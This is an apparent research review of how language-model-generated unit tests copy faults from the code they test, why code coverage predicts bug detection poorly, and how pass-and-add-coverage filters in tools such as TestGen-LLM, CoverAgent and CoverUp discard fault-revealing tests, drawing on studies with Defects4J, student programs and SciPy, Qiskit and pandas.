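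Java programs handle errors in catch blocks, which run only when an error occurs. To find out whether tests checked these blocks, the researchers emptied one at a time and reran the tests. Only about one change in ten made an assertion fail. The others went undetected either because no test had caused the error or because a test had caused it without checking what happened next. A coverage report would reveal the first problem, by showing that the block never ran, but not the second.

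A correct assertion can still miss errors in a returned object. When the researchers replaced an object with null, the tests detected the change in 83% of cases. When they instead returned an object of the right type built from default values, the tests detected the change in only 53 of 163 cases (33%). Many tests evidently checked that an object was returned but not what it contained. For example, a test like this might check that a shop order exists but not that its total is right. The tests detected changes to simpler values more often, and they detected 84% of changes across all returned values.

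GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 also tended to leave out negative numbers and empty values when they tested 700 simpler functions. That sample had no catch blocks and few returned objects, so it provides little evidence about how the models test either.

### Misprediction and copying

All the error rates so far come from code that the researchers assumed to be correct. When an assertion about such code is wrong, the model has usually mispredicted the result. The assertion `fee(10) == 0` is an example, because nothing in the function suggests that answer.

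When the code is faulty, a model may make another kind of error, copying, in which it correctly works out what the code returns and asserts that value, even though the code should have returned something else. The assertion `fee(50) == 5` is an example. On correct code, copying produces correct assertions, so the error rates above don't measure how common it is.

An assertion that mispredicts what the code does fails as soon as someone runs the test, and many tools discard failing tests automatically, but an assertion that copies a fault in the code passes. A low failure rate therefore means that a model is good at predicting what code does, which is also the skill it needs to copy a fault accurately.

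*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* gives an example from Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. The method `StringUtils.equals` should compare the characters in two pieces of text, regardless of which Java type holds them, such as `String` or `StringBuilder`. The faulty version used the comparison built into `String`, which returns false whenever the other value isn't also a `String`, so it reported that "abc" in a `String` and "abc" in a `StringBuilder` were different.

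The researchers gave a model the corrected method, and it wrote a test asserting that the two values are equal. They gave the same model the faulty method, with the same prompt template, and it wrote this:

```java
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The assertion correctly expects the faulty method to return false, and predicting that result requires some familiarity with how Java compares strings. But the test is fault-enforcing, because the assertion is wrong about what the method is meant to do.

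### Tests written from faulty code

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured how often generated tests are wrong, using 11 models and 470 small Python problems from HumanEval and two similar collections, MBPP and APPS. Each problem came with a written description and a correct solution. For the faulty version, they used a wrong solution that one of the models had produced. They asked the models for tests with five prompts and counted a test as correct if it passed on the correct solution.

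| The prompt contained | Correct tests |
| --- | --- |
| Description only | 72.4% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% |

When the models had a description, faulty code lowered the share of correct tests by 27 points. With faulty code in the prompt, 47% of tests were correct whether or not the models also had a description. With the description alone, 72% were correct. Someone who has a good description and doubts about the code would therefore get more correct tests by leaving the code out.

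The description did help the suites find faults. With both the description and the faulty code, the models wrote at least one correct test that exposed the fault for 63% of the problems, compared with 42% when they had only the faulty code. A suite needs just one such test, so it can expose a fault even if half its tests are wrong. These are small textbook-style problems, though, and a model can often infer a function's purpose from its name alone.

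Coverage was a much weaker sign of incorrect tests. When the prompt paired a description with faulty code instead of correct code, the share of correct tests fell from 73.9% to 47.1%, while the line coverage achieved by the correct tests fell only from 96.8% to 86.5%.

To find out how much of the harm came from tests copying the code's faults, Huang and colleagues also ran the tests on the faulty code. Tests written from faulty code passed on it 34.8% of the time, compared with 26.3% for tests written from correct code. The 8.5-point difference is a better indication of copying than the 34.8% itself, because weak tests also pass on the faulty code without copying its faults.

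Between the same two prompts, the share of correct tests fell by 15.3 points. If the share of weak tests stayed the same, copied faults would account for 8.5 of those points, and tests that fail on both versions would account for the other 6.8. If weak tests became rarer, which is possible, copying would account for more. The exact split can't be calculated from the averages, but copying accounts for at least about half of the extra errors unless weak tests became more common.

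Some of the remaining errors may come from the inputs. Huang and colleagues classified GPT-4's incorrect tests on HumanEval and found that about 95% or more had a wrong expected value in four of the five conditions. In the fifth, where the prompt contained only faulty code, 49% had a wrong input instead. Faulty code may therefore mislead a model about what a function accepts as well as what it returns.

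Faulty code reduced the share of correct tests less when the model had written the code itself. The share was 17.1 points lower for faulty code than for correct code when the code came from elsewhere, and 8.5 points lower when it was the model's own. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who lets one model write both the program and its tests, but the reason is unclear, and the results varied a lot between models.

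Huang and colleagues report that bug detection in real projects fell from 13.5% with corrected code to 7.1% with the original buggy code, a drop of 47%. The evidence is thinner than that figure suggests. They began with 993 bugs from BugsInPy and SWE-bench, but only 41 remained, mostly because the models wrote no correct tests for the others under either condition. Two of the 11 models account for about four-fifths of the drop, and five showed no change. These percentages also use a strict count, which credits a suite only if all its tests are correct. If we credit any correct test that finds the bug, detection fell only from 35.3% to 31.0%.

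### Judging an assertion instead of writing one

A model that writes a test chooses both the inputs and the expected value, so it can avoid the fault by accident. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* removed both choices by giving each model some code, a test prefix and a finished assertion, and asking for a one-word answer on whether the assertion was correct. The code was either the original or a mutant, and the assertion either passed or failed on the original, which gave four combinations. A model that understood the intended behaviour would do equally well whether or not the code was faulty.

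These are the shares of right answers when the prompt included the documentation and the whole class:

| Model | Correct assertion, correct code | Correct assertion, faulty code | Wrong assertion, correct code | Wrong assertion, faulty code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% | 48% | 77% |
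| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% | not given | not given |

Every model accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. One model rejected a correct assertion that a method returns the largest possible integer. Its explanation gave the expected value as −2, which was what the mutated code returned. GPT-4o-mini still relied mostly on the code after a warning that the code might contain a bug.

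The last column shows that the models rejected most wrong assertions about faulty code, but this is probably less encouraging than it looks, because many of those assertions were easy to reject. They were earlier failed attempts at testing the original code, and nobody had chosen them to agree with the mutants, so many would have been wrong about both versions. The experiment therefore has no separate result for the most troublesome case, an assertion like `fee(50) == 5` that is wrong and matches the faulty code.

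Tendencies to reject or accept too many assertions also affected the models' scores. DeepSeek V3 rejected 45% of the correct assertions even when the code was correct, while Codestral accepted about half of the wrong ones. Some of the rejections were based on quality rather than correctness. When the researchers asked for reasons, the models often described an assertion as true but too limited in what it checked.

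Models were less accurate when names no longer indicated intent. In another experiment, the researchers used tests written by developers, with names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, which nearly states the expected result. They renamed the tests to `test0` and so on, and variables such as `path` to `var0`. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%, DeepSeek V3's from 49.9% to 39.7%, and Codestral's only from 88.6% to 84.9%. Renaming the tests alone had a small and inconsistent effect, so most of the loss came when the researchers also renamed the variables.

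This matters for tools that combine EvoSuite with a language model. EvoSuite writes the inputs and uses generic names like `test0`, so the model has little besides the code to help it work out the expected value. Copying is most likely under these conditions.

### When the model expects a different program

Models sometimes write assertions that don't match the code they are given. Haroon and colleagues took programs for which a model had written a fully passing test suite, changed one line in each so that the program behaved differently, and asked the same model, in a fresh session, to write tests for the new version. In a Python program that counts the distinct strings in a list, they changed the loop to skip the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the answer 10, but the altered program returned 9.

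The experiment covered eight models and 22,374 program variants, including some whose edits left behaviour unchanged. For the edits that changed behaviour, the models wrote 119,163 tests, of which 23,977 failed. When the researchers ran the failing tests on the original programs, 23,737 (99%) passed and also executed the part of the code that had been altered.

Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data and not reasoning about the code they had been given. The programs came from Project CodeNet, a public dataset, so the models may well have seen them before. But the result is also consistent with the models making a sensible guess about what the program was for. A program that reads a number n and then n − 1 strings looks like a mistake, and a careful human tester might also expect it to count all n strings. Molinelli and colleagues avoided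 this ambiguity in their own study by using only assertions that developers had written after September 2024, too late to be in the models' training data.

The 99% figure is also less striking given how Haroon and colleagues set up the experiment. They kept only programs on which the model had made no mistakes the first time, then changed a single line. That left few other reasons for a test to fail, so most failures were likely to involve that line.

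Whether these 23,737 tests are errors depends on which version of the program is right. The researchers treated the edit as a new requirement, which makes each test a misprediction. If the edit had been a developer's mistake, the same tests would have correctly revealed a fault. Neither the model nor a person could tell from the code alone which is the case.

Edits that left a program's behaviour unchanged also caused failures. When the researchers added empty branches, renamed variables misleadingly or rewrote comparisons such as `x < 10` in an equivalent form, the average pass rate fell from 100% to 79%. Part of that fall was probably inevitable, because the starting figure was 100% only after the researchers had discarded every program with a failing test, and a second attempt at the same program would not always go as well. The rest suggests that superficial changes can cause mispredictions.

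### Whether better models copy less

Mispredictions should become rarer as models get better at following code. There is less reason to expect copying to become rarer, and a few results suggest the opposite. GPT-5-mini was the best of the five models at recognising correct assertions about correct code, but it also had the largest drop, 27 points, when the code was faulty. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo were among the strongest models, and faulty code raised the share of their tests that passed on that code by an average of 16 and 17 points, more than for any other model. However, they found no strong correlation between a model's coding ability and how much faulty code reduces the correctness of its tests.

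GPT-5 Mini adapted best to the edited programs, with 83% of its tests passing on the altered code, compared with 56% for GPT-5.2. Haroon and colleagues describe GPT-5 Mini as resilient and GPT-5.2 as fragile. But if a developer's latest edit had been a mistake, GPT-5.2's tests would have been more likely to expose it.

The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and neither was among the strongest available by the end of 2026. Shi and colleagues tested both only on functions they took to be correct. The low rate of wrong assertions they found suggests that these models rarely mispredict, but it doesn't show how often they would copy a fault.

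## When coverage predicts bug detection

Coverage can't measure whether assertions are correct, but it could predict how many bugs a suite detects if suites that run more code also tend to check it better. Researchers have looked for this link in tests written by developers and, more recently, by language models. Their results depend on which suites they compared and on whether the model was given correct or faulty code.

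### Suites drawn from developers' tests

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 test suites from the existing tests of five large Java projects. Each suite was a random selection of a fixed number of tests, from 3 to 3,000. They used Kendall's τ to measure the correlation between a suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of suites in which the one with higher coverage also kills more mutants, minus the share in which it kills fewer. A τ of 0 means coverage doesn't help rank the suites, and a τ of 0.8 means it ranks nine pairs in ten correctly.

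With suites of all sizes mixed, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95 in every project. But a bigger suite covers more code and kills more mutants because it has more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlations always fell. For the date library Joda Time, they fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, they fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful.

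The result also depended on how the study calculated the mutation score. The raw score is the share of all the program's mutants that a suite kills, while the normalised score counts only mutants in code the suite runs. The raw score tends to rise with coverage because a test can't kill a mutant in a line it never runs. The normalised score is more relevant to assertions because it measures how well a suite checks the code it does run. Among suites of the same size, coverage generally had a moderate correlation with the raw score (0.4 to 0.7) and a low one with the normalised score (under 0.4).

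*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, was more favourable to coverage. It compared whole suites from many open-source projects and found that statement coverage predicted mutation kills better than branch or path coverage did. It used this design because developers seldom choose between suites for one program and usually just want to know whether their suite is any good.

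Holmes later worked with Rahul Gopinath, who had co-written the more favourable study, and others to find out why their two studies disagreed. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that holding suite size constant is a mistake. Developers add a test to exercise something new, not to reach a set number of tests, and each addition makes the suite larger, raises its coverage and may find a bug. If extra tests are part of how higher coverage leads to more bugs found, holding their number constant hides part of the effect.

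Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic way of choosing tests. For each of 231 real bugs from Defects4J, they picked developers' tests at random and kept a test only if it added coverage. These suites were more likely to detect the bug than the same number of tests picked purely at random. They did at least as well as suites whose tests were chosen for killing mutants, until there was no more coverage to gain.

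This is probably the strongest evidence in favour of coverage, and it comes from real bugs. However, developers had written and kept every test in the pool, so a test chosen for its coverage usually had a sound assertion. Coverage was also a poor guide to which tests a project could do without. When Chen and colleagues reduced a bug-detecting suite while keeping its coverage the same, the smaller suite often missed the bug.

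Researchers also disagree about whether mutation score predicts bug detection. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) found that it correlated with the detection of 357 real bugs, independently of coverage. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found that the correlations became weak in both C and Java when suite size was fixed. Even so, the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real bugs than random suites of the same size. One reason for the weak correlations is that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs, so most of the score was unrelated to detecting them.

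Chen and colleagues also offer a statistical reason. A suite either detects a particular bug or it doesn't, and a correlation with a yes-or-no result can't reach 1. If 90% of the suites detect the bug, the highest possible correlation is about 0.58, so even a score that predicted detection perfectly would seem only moderately correlated with it. This objection weakens the result from Papadakis and colleagues but doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured a share of mutants rather than a yes-or-no result.

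### Eleven models and 318 faulty methods

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated both size-controlled studies with tests written by language models. It used 318 methods from Defects4J, each in a faulty and a fixed version. Eleven models wrote the tests, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 settings. Each setting produced one suite from each version of every method, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests.

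A suite counted as detecting a bug if it had at least one fault-revealing test, one that passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one. This criterion doesn't penalise incorrect assertions, so a suite with one fault-revealing test and nine invalid ones scores the same as a suite with ten good tests. A high correlation between coverage and detection therefore wouldn't show that coverage predicts how many assertions are right.

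Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlations in three ways.

- **Pooled:** They drew 100 methods at random, each with a suite from any of the models, and worked out the average coverage and the share of bugs detected. They repeated this 1,000 times and correlated the two figures.
- **Within one model:** They did the same, but took all the suites from a single model.
- **Between models:** They reduced each of the 13 settings to one coverage figure and one detection rate, and correlated those.

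These are the results for tests written from the fixed code. They use Pearson's r, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a straight line.

| Correlation with bugs detected | Pooled | Within one model | Between models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement coverage | 0.37 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Branch coverage | 0.39 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.86 |
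| Modified condition coverage | 0.38 | mostly below 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.48 | below 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.51 | below 0.4 | 0.49 |

Modified condition coverage is a stricter measure, for which the tests must try the possible combinations of conditions inside each decision.

Squaring the correlation r gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. Between models, branch coverage accounts for about 74% of the variation in bugs detected. Within one model, coverage would account for only 4% if the correlation were 0.2.

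Differences in coverage between models probably reflect general ability. A stronger model reaches more branches and also writes better assertions, so coverage and bug detection rise together even if neither causes the other. Within a single model, where ability is constant, most of the correlation disappears. The data fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

The number of tests doesn't explain the result. When Zhao and colleagues took exactly 5 or 10 tests from each suite, the correlation between models for branch coverage was still 0.86, and with 3 tests it was 0.68. They suggest that a model writes more tests for a method that needs more, whereas the earlier studies set suite sizes arbitrarily and filled the suites with tests drawn from the whole project.

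The 0.86 correlation is uncertain, though, because it comes from only 13 points, and two of the models supply two points each. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.96. It is also the highest of six coverage correlations, and it depends on how the methods are combined. The figures above average the methods' percentages, so every method counts equally. When Zhao and colleagues instead added up the branches of all the methods, long methods counted for more and the correlation fell to 0.54. The experiment also used only Java and a single style of prompt.

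### When the model sees the faulty version

The figures so far are for regression testing, in which the model writes its tests from correct code. When the models wrote tests from the faulty version, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, under 0.4, in all three views, even in the comparison between models, where it had been predictive in regression testing. If a model copies the fault into its assertions, its tests can run the faulty statement without revealing the fault.

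Mutation score can't measure whether a suite detects a bug already in the code, because mutation testing has to start with tests that pass on the original code. The correct test `fee(50) == 0` fails on the faulty `fee` function, so the score would be for a suite without the one test that exposed the bug. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate mutation scores for the faulty versions.

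### Choosing between suites from one model

A team that has chosen a model might generate several test suites and keep the one with the highest coverage. The results suggest that this is a poor way to find bugs, because the correlation between coverage and bug detection is weakest among suites from the same model.

That is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues didn't test it. Each model wrote only one suite for each version of a method, so the correlations within a model compare suites for different methods. Bugs are much harder to detect in some methods than in others, which adds noise. Coverage might do better at ranking several suites for the same method, but testing this would require generating those suites.

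Nobody had selected or revised these suites to raise their coverage either, so the correlations don't show what would happen if a tool did. A tool can raise coverage by adding calls with loose or wrong assertions, and coverage would then no longer reflect how good the model is at testing. Zhao and colleagues leave open when techniques that improve coverage or mutation scores also help find more bugs.

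Tests generated to satisfy a coverage criterion can find fewer faults than random tests. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, an older study by Gay, Staats and colleagues, compared tests generated for four coverage criteria with the same number of random tests on seven systems: four from avionics, a model of a spacecraft docking and two parts of a medical infusion pump. In the avionics systems, the tests for three of the criteria found up to 40.6% fewer faults than the random ones. In the other three systems, the coverage-directed tests generally matched or beat random tests at finding artificial faults, but they did up to 93.4% worse on the real faults that came with the two pump systems.

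Gay and colleagues also tried generating random tests first and then keeping a subset that preserved the coverage. These suites sometimes found up to 13.1% more faults than purely random suites of the same size. Coverage therefore worked better for choosing among existing tests than as a target for generating new ones, which fits what Chen and colleagues found for developers' tests. All of the suites used the same oracles, so the losses came only from the choice of inputs. A language model also writes the expected values, and those can be wrong too.

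### Python classes with full coverage

Al-Ahmad and colleagues provide a second test of coverage with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They gave ten model configurations four prompts for each of 100 Python classes, which produced 4,000 suites. They used mutants in place of real bugs and analysed only the 2,099 suites (just over half) on which the mutation tool ran to completion.

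Among the suites that ran, coverage had almost no relationship with mutation score. The correlation was 0.11 for line coverage and 0.10 for branch coverage. The main reason is probably that coverage varied so little. Median line and branch coverage were both 100% for all 40 combinations of model and prompt, while average mutation scores ranged from 84% to 96%.

These results therefore don't contradict the 0.86 correlation from Zhao and colleagues, who pool individual suites from every model, which is closer to the pooled view than to a comparison between models. The results do suggest that the correlation is strong only when the code is hard to cover. On small self-contained classes, current models mostly reach maximum coverage, so a team comparing them would learn very little from it.

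Asking for more coverage didn't help much either. Three of the prompts asked for full or high coverage, while the shortest asked only for comprehensive tests of every method. The shortest prompt's suites reached the same medians and ran 57% of the time, compared with 49% to 52% for the others. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the coverage instructions may not have caused the difference.

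Coverage also didn't reflect how often the models failed to produce a working suite. Among the suites that ran, those from DeepSeek's chat model averaged above 99.5% line coverage with every prompt, but only 11 to 25 suites out of 100 ran, depending on the prompt. A team that looked only at coverage would have rated this model about as highly as GPT-5.2 with reasoning, which produced working suites for 72 to 84 of the classes.

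### Where to rely on coverage

Coverage is a dependable way to find code that no test runs, whether or not that code is correct. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend this use but reject coverage as a target.

A team can also reasonably use coverage to compare models if it trusts the code they write tests for. Mature code with few known bugs is a good choice, but it should be complicated enough that the models don't all score close to 100%. Branch coverage, averaged over the functions, has the best record so far. Alongside that average, the team should report how many test suites failed to run, because a model can score well on the few that work.

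If the code may already contain the bug, a better way to compare models is to use past bugs the team has since fixed. Each model writes tests from the old faulty version, and the team counts how many bugs are revealed by at least one of that model's tests. This takes more work than running a coverage tool, but it measures bug detection directly.

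## Keeping only tests that pass and add coverage

Some tools use coverage in their acceptance filter, the rule for keeping or discarding each generated test. Under the most common rule, a test must pass on the code under test and execute something that the existing tests missed.

### From generated test to accepted test

Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe an influential version of this filter. Their tool, TestGen-LLM, adds tests to the ones that Meta's engineers have already written for Instagram and Facebook. A language model proposes the new tests, and each test then goes through these steps:

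1. The tool tries to build the test with the rest of the app, and discards it if that fails.
2. It runs the test and discards it if it fails.
3. It repeats the run until it has five results, and discards the test unless all five are passes. This removes flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail even though nothing has changed.
4. It measures coverage and discards the test if it adds none.
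5. It sends the remaining tests to an engineer for review, along with a report of the coverage they add.

In a trial on two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% also passed reliably, and 25% also increased coverage. So about a quarter of the tests that built failed at least once, and more than half of the reliable ones added no coverage.

Meta didn't release the code, so Qodo, then called Codium, wrote its own version, CoverAgent, and announced it in *We created the first open-source implementation of Meta’s TestGen–LLM*. CoverAgent runs for up to five rounds by default and stops early if it reaches a coverage target. After each round, it steers the model away from writing tests like the ones that failed.

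*CoverUp* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2024) describes a Python tool that tries to repair failing tests before discarding them. CoverUp first measures the coverage of the existing tests and finds the functions with unexecuted lines. It shows the language model each function, with those lines numbered, and asks for tests that execute them. If a new test passes and raises coverage, CoverUp saves it. Otherwise it sends the model the error message, or tells it that coverage hasn't improved, and asks for a better version. Nearly 40% of its successful tests came from these follow-up messages.

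CoverUp also prompts the model to include assertions and make sure each test is correct, but the tool can check only whether the test passes and what it covers.

Newer tools still use repair loops. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (Lee, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents MockMill, which writes tests for Java classes. When a test fails, MockMill by default treats the test as wrong and prompts the model to fix it, repeating this until every test passes or it runs out of attempts. Users who suspect a bug in the program can inspect the failing tests themselves.

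### The shipping-fee tests in the loop

Suppose a tool starts with no tests for the faulty `fee`, which charges 5 for an order of exactly 50 when shipping should be free. The model proposes five tests, and the tool checks them one at a time.

| Test, in order | Result on the faulty `fee` | Statements covered so far | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `fee(50) == 0` | fails | 0 of 3 | discard |
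| `fee(50) == 5` | passes | 2 of 3 | keep |
| `fee(10) == 0` | fails | 2 of 3 | discard |
| `fee(60) == 0` | passes | 3 of 3 | keep |
| `fee(10) == 5` | passes | 3 of 3 | discard |

The final suite has two passing tests and 100% coverage, but the tool has discarded `fee(50) == 0`, which reveals the fault, and kept `fee(50) == 5`, which enforces it. The same thing happened in the audit of 100 assertions, where deleting the failing ones removed all eight that revealed the fault.

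The order of the tests also matters. If `fee(10) == 5` had come before `fee(50) == 5`, the tool would have kept the correct test and discarded the one that enforces the fault, because both execute the same statements. The coverage rule can also remove a useful test. On the corrected `fee`, `fee(50) == 0` passes but adds no coverage if the suite already has `fee(60) == 0`. The tool would discard it, even though it is the only one of the five tests that would catch a later change from `>=` back to `>`.

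A repair loop can do more damage than discarding the failing tests. When `fee(50) == 0` fails, the tool reports that the function returned 5 and prompts the model for a correction. The model can't change `fee`, so if it keeps the same input and checks for an exact value, the only passing version is `fee(50) == 5`. The repaired test then enforces the fault that the original revealed. The model might instead change the input to 60, which would make the test correct but stop it from revealing the fault.

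The filter can keep fault-enforcing tests and discard correct ones even when the model hasn't copied the faulty behaviour from the code. Some of TestGen-LLM's prompts contained only the existing tests, not the class under test, so the model had to predict the expected values without seeing the code. If it writes one test that expects `fee(50)` to return 0 and another that expects 5, the filter will keep the second because the faulty code returns 5.

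### Why the designers discard failures

Alshahwan and colleagues acknowledge that a failing test may have found a bug, but they think the assertion is more likely to be wrong. They wanted a fully automatic process, and a tool can't distinguish the two cases without an oracle, so they keep only tests suitable for regression testing. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger also designed CoverUp for regression testing, and they note that test generators usually assume the code is correct.

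If the code under test behaves exactly as intended, every test that fails on it is invalid, so discarding failures removes the incorrect assertions. For example, both `fee(50) == 5` and `fee(10) == 0` fail on the corrected `fee` and should be discarded. A team with a mature program could get useful regression tests this way without reading thousands of failures.

At Meta, an engineer also had to approve each test. During events set aside for engineers to write tests, TestGen-LLM improved 11.5% of the classes it was applied to, and engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations. The acceptance rate shows engineers found the tests worth having, but it doesn't show how carefully they checked the expected values. In an early trial, the guaranteed coverage gains made the tests easy to accept.

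### 287 faulty student programs

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, tried CoverAgent and CoverUp on 287 faulty programs that students had written for four assignments in an introductory Python course at the National University of Singapore. Each program passed some of the course's tests and failed others, and each assignment had a reference solution.

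Both tools used GPT-4o and started without any tests. For comparison, Mathews and Nagappan had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, write a suite for each program without running it. They then ran every suite on both the faulty program and the reference solution.

| Result of the suite | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails on the faulty program, passes on the reference | 194 | 470 rejected | 400 rejected |
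| Fails on both | 66 | 1,296 rejected | 235 rejected |
| Passes on both | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Passes on the faulty program, fails on the reference | 12 | 171 | 62 |

CoverAgent's final suites validated the bug for 171 of the 287 programs (60%), meaning they passed on the faulty program and failed on the reference. CoverUp finished a suite for only 91 programs, and 62 of those suites (68%) validated the bug. Copilot, which had no filter, produced suites that validated the bug for 12 of the 287 programs (4%).

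The first row is the most direct evidence against the filters. The tools generated and then rejected 470 and 400 suites that would have revealed a bug. But several of these attempts can belong to the same program, so the totals don't show how many of the 287 bugs the tools could have exposed.

Counting whole suites also exaggerates the difference between CoverAgent and Copilot. Every test in a filtered suite passes on the faulty program, so a single fault-enforcing test puts the suite in the last row. CoverAgent's 60% is therefore not the share of its tests that were wrong. Copilot's suites could include failing tests. A suite with one fault-revealing test and one fault-enforcing test fails on both programs and is counted in the second row, so more than 12 of Copilot's suites may have contained a fault-enforcing test.

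The table shows that 78 of Copilot's suites (27%) failed on the reference. Any suite with a fault-enforcing test must fail there, so at most 78 could have contained one. CoverAgent's 171 is far above that limit. CoverUp's 62 suites cover 22% of all the programs, which is within the possible range for Copilot. CoverUp was less likely than CoverAgent to leave a program with tests that validated its bug, but mainly because it usually failed to produce a suite at all.

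Copilot may also have used a different model and prompt, so the filter may account for only part of the difference. The assignments were short beginners' exercises, and a model can often infer what such a function is meant to do even when the code is wrong. An unfiltered model would probably write fewer correct tests for a large application.

Mathews and Nagappan also looked at a few bugs from real projects. In SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, the Morse code for the digit 1 lacked its initial dot for more than three years. When given the faulty implementation, CoverUp and CoverAgent both discarded the tests that encoded a 1. Their final suites didn't assert the wrong Morse code, because they didn't check that digit at all.

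Another bug, in the web framework Django, crashed a function when dates included a time zone. The tools stopped generating tests once they met the coverage target, so they reached high coverage without testing different time zones properly.

### Faults in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

In a study from October 2026, Charoosaei and colleagues tested the same design on larger programs. They took 145 pull requests from the Python projects SciPy (a scientific library), Qiskit (a quantum-computing framework) and pandas (a data-analysis library). A pull request is a proposed change that developers can review before adding it to a project. The projects had already accepted them all, so the researchers treated the resulting code as the reference.

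They then created faulty versions in three stages.

1. They made 60,780 mutants by changing details such as a comparison, a constant or a returned value, mostly in functions that the pull request had modified.
2. They ran the project's own tests and discarded every mutant that the tests caught, on the assumption that developers would not have accepted a change that failed them.
3. They showed a language model the original and mutated function and gave it up to eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. They discarded the mutant if it never succeeded.

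The second stage removed more than half of the testable mutants in SciPy and Qiskit, but only 16% in pandas. The third stage removed mutants that may not have changed the program's behaviour.

For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the diff between them, but not the reference. It had to write a test that covered the changed lines and had up to six turns to make the test pass. The researchers kept the tests that still failed, which an ordinary tool would have discarded, to count how many were fault-revealing.

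| Outcome | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Fault-enforcing, as a share of the tests that passed | 21% | 11% | 29% |

The last row, calculated from the study's counts, shows the tests a team would have received from a tool that discards failing tests. Between 11% and 29% of the accepted tests would have enforced the fault, and none would have revealed it.

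Depending on the project, 37–57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3–9% of the fault-revealing ones. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing component, so calling the code with its default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that this error should occur. A reviewer might find that suspicious, since default settings normally work.

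The low number of fault-revealing tests may understate how often the model wrote them. The study counted only the tests left after up to six turns, during which the model had to keep revising any test that failed. It may have changed some fault-revealing tests to match the code. The study had no comparison group in which the model could leave a test failing, so the results can't separate the effect of the filter from the model's tendency to copy the code.

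Charoosaei and colleagues recommend that tools report failing tests as possible bugs. In this experiment, 11–14% of the tests that still failed at the end revealed faults, so a developer would have had to read seven to nine failures to find one that did. For the student programs, the developer would have had to read about four rejected suites from CoverAgent or fewer than two from CoverUp. However, all of these programs had faults. On correct code, most failures would be false alarms, which Alshahwan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

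#### How far the result generalises

The 8.4–16.9% share of fault-enforcing tests was measured only among tests written for code with a fault that the project's tests had missed. The share would be lower in ordinary projects, where most changes don't contain such a fault. If one in twenty tested changes did, for example, roughly 0.4–0.8% of the generated tests would be fault-enforcing.

The faults may also be unrepresentative. The mutants were small edits, whereas real bugs often involve a misunderstood requirement or a missing case. The researchers found that many of the mutants revealed by tests were obvious and unrealistic. The third stage also kept only faults that a model could detect when it saw both versions, which the researchers think makes the share of fault-revealing tests too high. A stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might notice more faults, or it might just be better at making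 its tests pass.

The results also varied widely between pull requests. In 92 of the 145, at least one fault led to a fault-enforcing test. The other 53 had none, while a few small pull requests had rates above 75%. For SciPy, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from 8.4% to 26.2%.

#### What happened to the tests later

The researchers next followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests, putting the same fault back into each new version of the project. At the end, 83–91% of the tests still passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one. In almost all the other cases, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault, so the researchers could no longer insert it.

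This persistence is partly expected, because a test that records what a function does will normally keep passing if nobody changes the function. The researchers also didn't simulate developers who noticed the fault or corrected the test. The result does show that other changes to a project rarely expose a fault-enforcing test by accident.

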